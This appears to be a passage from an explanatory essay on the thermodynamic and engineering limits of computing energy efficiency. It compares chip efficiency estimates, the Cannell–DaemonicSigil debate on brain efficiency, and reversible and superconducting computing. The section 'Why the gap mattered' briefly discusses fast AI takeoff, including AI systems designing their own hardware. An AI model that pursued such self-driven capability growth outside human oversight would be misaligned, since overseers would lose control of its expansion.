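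The two estimates can be compared at 0.245 volts, a value Frank and Edwards consider and the midpoint of Epoch's range. Frank and Edwards get 4 × 10^-17 J per signal. Epoch's midpoints give 3.6 × 10^-19 J for a switch and its wire, about 110 times less. Some of the difference comes from Epoch's smaller transistors and shorter wires. But even the highest energy Epoch's ranges allow for a switch and its wire is only 1.5 × 10^-17 J, so Epoch's energy per switch looks too low for any device on the roadmap.

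However, a limit on the energy per signal doesn't determine how many signals a FLOP needs. Frank and Edwards find that efficiency rose about 40,000-fold between the leading supercomputers of 1997 and 2022. They attribute a factor of roughly 200 to better devices and another factor of 200 to better architecture. If devices can improve tenfold and designers can remove the tenfold overhead that Ho and colleagues found in the H100, efficiency would rise 100-fold, which is within Epoch's range.

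### How much room a 2026 chip has left

Rubin, the GPU that NVIDIA brought into full production in 2026, allows an updated comparison. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists 4 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. Its benchmark notes give an assumed power of 1,800 W per GPU.

| Precision | Rubin (FLOP/J) | Epoch's median ceiling (FLOP/J) | Remaining gain |
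|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 130-fold |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 120-fold |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 240-fold |

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives Rubin's power as 1.8 to 2.3 kW, and the higher figure would raise each of these gains by about a quarter. The table also shows that the n² rule is only approximate. Going from 16 to 8 bits makes Rubin 4.4 times as efficient, close to the predicted factor of four, but going from 8 to 4 bits only doubles its efficiency.

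The comparison is valid only if the ceiling and the chip's efficiency are for the same precision. Dividing Epoch's 4-bit ceiling by Rubin's 16-bit efficiency gives a remaining gain of 2,100 times, which is 16 times too high. Dividing the 16-bit ceiling by the efficiency calculated from the 50 × 10^15 operations per second that NVIDIA advertises for 4-bit inference (running a trained model) gives a gain of only 11 times, which is too low. The advertised figure is also "sparse", meaning it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips, whereas the table uses "dense" figures, which count only operations the chip performs.

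Leaving out the precision can be just as misleading. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Epoch's model, among other work, for a CMOS floor of about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 J) per operation, but doesn't give the precision. Rubin already uses only 51 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation. Epoch's median is equivalent to 0.2 femtojoules per operation at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits.

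Forethought's figure of 10^13 FLOP/J for current chips was too high in March 2025. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the H100 reaches 2.9 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 8 bits, and Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, reaches 4.2 × 10^12. Forethought's figure matches Rubin almost exactly, so its estimate of a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude between current chips and the ceiling is about right for a 2026 chip, if its ceiling is correct.

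Frank and Edwards see much less room for improvement. They expect the practical limit for an 8-bit operation to be about the energy the brain uses each time a synapse fires, which they put at 28.6 femtojoules (6.7 million kT, close to the figure derived from Lennie's numbers). Rubin uses 103 femtojoules, so by their estimate its efficiency could improve less than fourfold. But Rubin is already 3.4 times as efficient as the H100 at 8 bits, while the roadmap Frank and Edwards use projects only a twofold improvement in devices between 2022 and 2037. Some of Rubin's gain must therefore have come from better design, so a limit that assumes today's designs will probably underestimate how efficient chips can become.

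These are all peak figures for the chip alone. A complete system with eight Rubin GPUs draws about 24 kW, according to NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*. That is about 3 kW per GPU, which lowers the 8-bit figure to 5.8 × 10^12 FLOP/J. Sharma assumes only 10^12 FLOP/J for sustained AI work, to allow for data movement, cooling and idle time. Some of that loss could be recovered without better transistors.

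### Training runs, electricity bills and the next AI winter

An efficiency ceiling becomes a ceiling on computation once someone chooses an energy budget. Ho and colleagues took all the primary energy the world used in 2021, about 5 × 10^20 J, and imagined spending it on one year-long training run. At their 16-bit median this gives

5 × 10^20 J × 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J ≈ 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

They round this to 10^35, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. A factor of five either way gives a range of 3 × 10^34 to 7 × 10^35, and using 8-bit numbers would multiply the result by four. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy would cost about 14 trillion dollars. A more realistic budget is the electricity that all data centres used in 2024, which Sharma gives as 415 terawatt-hours. At the same efficiency, that would be enough for about 4 × 10^32 FLOP, still tens of millions of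 times GPT-4's training run.

Electricity has so far been a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 at 700 W for five years would cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a tenth of the chip's $30,000 price. The share has hardly changed since. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, a profile of a Blackwell chip, gives an all-in power of 1.9 kW and a cost to the largest cloud companies of $2.26 an hour. At the same electricity price, power would account for 19 cents of that, or about 8%.

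Electricity would be a larger share of the cost of computing if hardware became much cheaper. If everything except the B300's power were free, computing on it would cost about one-twelfth as much as it does now. Any further fall in price would have to come from cheaper electricity or greater efficiency, so a limit on FLOP/J would eventually limit FLOP per dollar.

*The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, a 2020 LessWrong post by hippke, argued that the newest transistors used only 1,175 times the Landauer limit per switch. It predicted that, on the trend at the time, the remaining room for improvement would run out in about 20 years, or 10 after allowing for wires and other losses. AI could then no longer advance by using more computation, and progress might slow into another "winter".

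That deadline falls between 2030 and 2040, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. But by the post's own figures, electricity accounted for $350,000 of the $5 million needed to train GPT-3, or 7%, so energy is unlikely to be the first obstacle. The gap of three orders of magnitude is also for a single switch, while one reader calculated that a PlayStation 5 was ten orders of magnitude from the limit per FLOP. Much of that larger gap exists because each operation uses many switches, and better design and lower precision can reduce that number.

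Other readers objected that AI also advances through better algorithms. One cited an OpenAI study which found that training an image classifier had become 44 times as efficient in seven years. GPUs, whose efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, would have become only six times as efficient in that time.

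## Where the assumptions are disputed: reliability, wires and reversible computing

Estimates of how far the brain is from its thermodynamic limit range from a factor of about ten to millions, mostly because people disagree about which limit to use. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky called the brain's computation "something like half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit". His reason was that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before they can fire again, but he gave no calculation.

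Jacob Cannell, a programmer who works on deep learning, takes the opposite view. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell (2022) concluded that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. He used that conclusion to argue against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023). Within days, DaemonicSigil (2023), a user of the forum LessWrong, replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*.

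### Why the gap mattered

The underlying dispute was about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cannell reasoned that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware can improve by about that much after AI matches the brain. That would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, but AI systems designing their own hardware could do it much faster. If the brain is already near the limits, little improvement is possible after AI matches it, and takeoff should be slower.

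Several readers accepted much of the physics but rejected the conclusion. In the LessWrong thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), one commenter pointed out that an AI using 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. Such an AI would use 20 kW, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell replied that just 250 million such systems would need 5 terawatts, which Cannell estimated was more power than the world produced, but agreed that chips were by far the scarcer resource.

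The commenter seems right. Another 250 million workers of human ability or better would transform the world, so a brain near the limit would rule out only one route to a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes vastly more efficient than the brain on ordinary hardware.

### The energy that keeps a bit reliable

Cannell's first technical argument is that kT ln 2 is too little energy for a useful bit. The chance that thermal noise carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is about e^(-E/kT). At room temperature, kT ln 2 is 0.018 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10^-19 J). A barrier that low gives a 50% chance of error, which makes the bit useless. The chance is about 2% at 0.1 eV and 2 × 10^-17 at 1 eV. Cannell therefore assumes 0.1 to 1 eV per bit, and the higher figure is 56 times the Landauer limit.

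DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but denies that erasing the bit must turn all of the barrier's energy into heat. A machine can recover most of that energy and release only about kT ln 2. The experiment by Jun and colleagues supports this, because slow erasure took only 0.71 kT of work even though the barrier was 13 kT (0.34 eV) high.

Cannell answered that any conventional computer does lose the whole amount, which is true of today's chips. Their logic circuits write a 1 by connecting a wire to a fixed-voltage supply, and a 0 by connecting the wire to ground and letting the charge drain. But Frank and Edwards say there is no fundamental reason why that energy has to become heat. The 1 eV figure is a reasonable assumption about conventional hardware, but it isn't a thermodynamic minimum.

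### Analogue synapses

Cannell's second argument concerns synapses, which represent numbers by amounts of charge or chemical rather than by digits. A signal made of N randomly moving carriers fluctuates by about √N, so telling 2^8 levels apart takes roughly (2^8)^2, or 65,000, carriers. Cannell rounds this to 100,000 for an 8-bit multiplication. DaemonicSigil gives the resulting energy as about 6,000 eV, more than 300,000 times the Landauer limit.

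The result depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because deep learning seems to need 5 to 8 bits per connection, but also cites measurements of around 5 bits in synapses of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. Each bit removed cuts the number of carriers by a factor of four, so the minimum would be 64 times lower at 5 bits than at 8. Cannell responds that synapses vary in precision and the most precise ones dominate the total.

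DaemonicSigil objects that nothing in physics requires the multiplication to be analogue. A digital one could release less than 0.32 eV, the energy needed to erase two 8-bit inputs at 0.02 eV per bit. However, that figure leaves out the intermediate results, so it assumes a circuit that undoes them all. The efficient digital multiplier in Carlsmith's report erases 512 bits, which takes at least 9 eV at the Landauer limit. If each erasure loses 1 eV, as Cannell assumes, the total is 512 eV, and an ordinary multiplier with 3,000 transistors would lose about 3,000 eV. Switching from analogue to digital therefore saves little on conventional hardware. The large savings come from recovering the energy in each bit, so this objection, like the one about reliability, depends on whether that energy can be recovered.

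A commenter in the prize thread questioned how a synapse could be within even a factor of 1,000 of the limit. The commenter's reason was that a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules to pass on a spike, then pumps them back, and each of those movements is irreversible. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than handle one bit, because it stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. The commenter was not persuaded that any of this required so many molecules.

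### Moving a bit

In Cannell's model, a wire is a chain of computers, each about a nanometre long, that only pass a bit along. Each loses the same 0.1 to 1 eV as any other device, so a wire uses about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 J) per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, and 10 femtojoules at 0.1 volts. For all the brain's wiring at about 10 bits per second, the total is 0.1 to 1 W. Cannell considers the model well supported because it matches the measured energy of real wires.

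The match may reflect ordinary voltages more than a physical minimum. Charging a wire takes energy equal to its capacitance times the voltage squared. With the capacitance that Ho and colleagues used, a millimetre of wire takes 200 femtojoules at 1 volt, close to Cannell's figure, but only 2 femtojoules at 0.1 volts, a fifth of Cannell's figure. The wire would still be reliable at 0.1 volts, because its thermal noise is only about 0.14 millivolts. Noise acts on the charge of the whole wire, so reliability doesn't require spending energy again at every nanometre.

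DaemonicSigil goes further, arguing that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell agrees that light and superconductors can carry signals without this loss, but thinks light's wavelength is too long for the short connections within a chip and superconducting wires are impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil replies that these are engineering difficulties, which future inventors might overcome.

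An experiment with a superconducting chip has since shown that the minimum is not a physical limit. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes a ring of 256 superconducting switches, spaced 50 micrometres apart and cooled to 4.2 K. The bits are tiny whirlpools of current that a steady bias current pushes around the ring. From the bias current, the researchers calculated the energy lost each time a bit passes a switch. This loss stayed below kT ln 2 at speeds up to 1.4 billion laps per second.

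At 4.2 K the Landauer limit is 4.0 × 10^-23 J, so moving a bit one millimetre on this chip can take less than 10^-21 J. That is more than ten million times less than Cannell's lower figure, or over 100,000 times less if we include the energy an ideal refrigerator would use. But the switches are hundreds of times further apart than the transistors in a GPU, so Cannell may still be right that such wires are impractical for AI chips.

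### What Cannell conceded

A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post complained that the phrase "near thermodynamic efficiency limits" sounds much stronger than a claim about the computers people currently know how to build. Cannell called this fair and agreed to say "limits for conventional computation" in future.

Cannell did not think the concession helped Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had blamed the brain's inefficiency on ion pumping, which would be an odd complaint if he were comparing the brain with an exotic reversible machine. The scenario Cannell was disputing also involved an AI that rewrites its own code while running on ordinary GPUs. Cannell compared his task to showing that a planned nuclear test won't set fire to the atmosphere, which doesn't require proof that no future technology could.

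Yudkowsky's sentence, though, refers to the thermodynamic limit at the brain's temperature, and by that standard half a million is if anything too low. The energy per synaptic event derived from Lennie's figures is about ten million times the Landauer limit. It is about 30 times even Cannell's minimum of 6,000 eV, although it includes the energy of sending the spike.

Cannell also argues that evolution probably made brains efficient, since cells copy DNA with close to the minimum energy. Riedel drew the opposite lesson from engineering in conversation with Open Philanthropy. Engineers have built power plants that come close to their thermodynamic bounds, but no useful, scalable computer is near the Landauer limit. Computing near the limit seems extraordinarily hard, and brains may not have managed it even if they are very efficient in other ways.

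### How units change the gap

Sharma's 2026 comparison of hardware also gives a gap of six orders of magnitude, but for a different reason. Sharma assumes that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s on 20 W, or 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J, and compares this with a Landauer limit of 3.5 × 10^20 per joule. The limit counts bit erasures, while the brain's figure counts whole arithmetic operations. Sharma warns that the two are "not strictly commensurable" but still describes the gap as the headroom available to an ideal computer.

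Putting both in the same units requires dividing the limit by the number of erasures per operation. The table shows the results for one erasure, for Forethought's figure of 10, and for 500, which is close to the number for the efficient digital multiplier.

| Erasures per operation | Gap if the brain does 10^15 FLOP/s | Gap at 10^16 FLOP/s | Gap at 10^17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000,000 | 700,000 | 70,000 |
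| 10 | 700,000 | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| 500 | 14,000 | 1,400 | 140 |

Sharma's six orders of magnitude is the middle of the top row. With 500 erasures, the gap shrinks to three orders. If each erasure also loses 1 eV, as Cannell assumes, the smallest gap in the table falls from a factor of 140 to 2.5, and the brain looks almost perfectly efficient. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite the same 20 W, because the result depends on how many operations they attribute to the brain and how wasteful a computer they compare it with.

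### Computing without erasing

The gap has no fixed upper limit if a computer can avoid erasing bits. For example, copying a bit into a blank memory cell erases nothing, so in theory it can release arbitrarily little heat.

But blanking a used memory cell is an erasure, so a machine that needs blank cells for every task only moves the energy use elsewhere. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that the Landauer limit applies again to each bit the machine acquires if it must return to its starting condition after each task and one counts the preparation of blank memory.

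A reversible computer avoids this by writing each intermediate result into a blank cell, copying the final answer elsewhere, and then running the whole calculation backwards. The backward run returns the intermediate cells to blank without erasing them, so only the input and the answer remain. For the 8-bit multiplier, this would avoid the 512 erasures. If the program no longer needed the numbers, it could undo the answer as well and erase only the 16 input bits.

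Running backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and the computer needs enough memory to hold every intermediate result at once. It can save memory by clearing intermediate results in stages, but then it has to repeat some of the work. Frank told Open Philanthropy that the best designs will be reversible only up to the point where the overhead outweighs the energy saved, and that this point will shift as reversible devices get better and cheaper (*A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank*, 2020).

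Cannell raises a further problem in the prize thread. A conventional chip restores each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every step, which removes small errors before they build up. A reversible chip doesn't, so it has to correct errors separately, and correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong. But the minimum heat from this erasure is small if errors are rare. With one random error per million steps, correction has to erase only about 0.00002 bits per step. The circuits that find the errors would probably use far more energy than this minimum.

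Frank estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

### Recovering the charge

Reversible logic saves energy only on hardware that recovers the energy in its signals. Adiabatic circuits do this by raising the supply voltage gradually instead of connecting a wire to full voltage at once. The voltage across the circuit's resistance then stays small throughout, and so does the heat. For a wire of capacitance C, charged to voltage V through a resistance R over a time t much longer than RC,

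heat = CV² × RC/t

Sudden charging loses half of CV². If the charging time t is 100 times RC, the loss is 50 times smaller, and doubling the time halves it again, as with the slow erasures of a single bit. The circuit recovers the charge by lowering the voltage just as gradually, and the power supply stores the energy for the next cycle. Frank and Edwards describe a resonant supply that lost about 0.2% of its energy per cycle in simulations with a simple load.

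The logic has to be reversible too. A circuit can remove charge from a wire with little heat loss only if the supply starts at the wire's voltage, so it needs a separate record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If it has discarded that record, it can't reliably match the supply to the wire before connecting them, and the charge rushes out, losing energy as heat.

Slowing operations down saves energy only up to a point, because transistors leak current all the time and a longer operation loses more energy to leakage. In theory, efficiency is highest when leakage accounts for half of the power.

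Frank and Edwards modelled a future chip running at 0.245 volts on 0.01 W. Adiabatic circuits used about 400 times less energy than conventional ones at the same voltage, and about 2,400 times less than those at the roadmap's standard voltage. The advantage shrinks at higher power because an adiabatic chip's speed rises only with the square root of its power, while a conventional chip's speed rises in proportion. Adiabatic circuits waste more energy per operation when they switch faster. By that rule, a 400-fold advantage at 0.01 W would be only about fourfold at 100 W. Keeping the full saving would mean spreading the work over many more transistors, perhaps in stacked layers, and paying for the extra silicon.

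These gains have been modelled but not measured. In Frank and Edwards' simulations of an older manufacturing process, the best adiabatic circuits lost about 2 × 10^-18 J per transistor, still 700 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2.

Superconducting hardware has come closer to the Landauer limit, but not yet while performing logic. Tolpygo and colleagues also tested a ring that included nSQUIDs, superconducting devices proposed as parts for reversible computers. The ring only moved bits around, yet it lost about 16 times the limit per shift. The researchers attribute the loss to unexpected energy barriers where the nSQUIDs meet the ring's other circuits, which a better design might remove.

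### Why cooling does not lower the total

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a cold memory can erase a bit with less heat. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied such a memory at 4.2 K. Their bit is a single vortex, a whirlpool of current in a thin niobium film, and it can settle in either of two spots a few nanometres apart. They pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current, tracked it with a magnetic sensor and calculated the energy loss from the lag between the force and its motion. At best, a full cycle of strong pushing dissipated about four times the Landauer limit.

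The whirlpool starts each push in a known place, so a full cycle does not count as an erasure. Fridman and colleagues therefore simulated an erasure from a random starting position and found an energy loss of about five times the limit at 150,000 operations per second. When they drove the real device slowly and gently enough, it lost less than kT ln 2 per cycle. This did not break the limit, because the whirlpool was hopping between the two spots by itself thousands of times a second and so could not store a bit for a full cycle. Pairs of spots with a higher barrier between them would hold the bit far longer, but took more energy to switch, because the whirlpool lost energy as heat each time it dropped into the other spot.

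Five times the limit at 4.2 K is 2 × 10^-22 J, only a fourteenth of the Landauer limit at room temperature. But something has to carry the heat out of the cold chamber. The second law requires a refrigerator that removes heat Q at temperature T_cold and releases it at T_room to do work of at least Q × (T_room/T_cold − 1). Adding the original Q gives a total of Q × T_room/T_cold. For an erasure at the limit,

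total = kT_cold ln 2 × T_room/T_cold = kT_room ln 2

The energy needed for cooling cancels the benefit of running the superconducting bit at a low temperature. With ideal cooling, the bit would take five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need more work than ideal ones. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, a TechRadar report on the device, notes that refrigeration considerably reduces the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Cooling from 300 K to 4.2 K multiplies the energy by at least 71, which would cut that advantage to about 14,000-fold.

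Cooling can still save energy overall by reducing losses unrelated to erasure, such as those from resistance in wires and leakage in transistors. At 4.2 K, it has to reduce those losses by a factor of at least 71 to break even.
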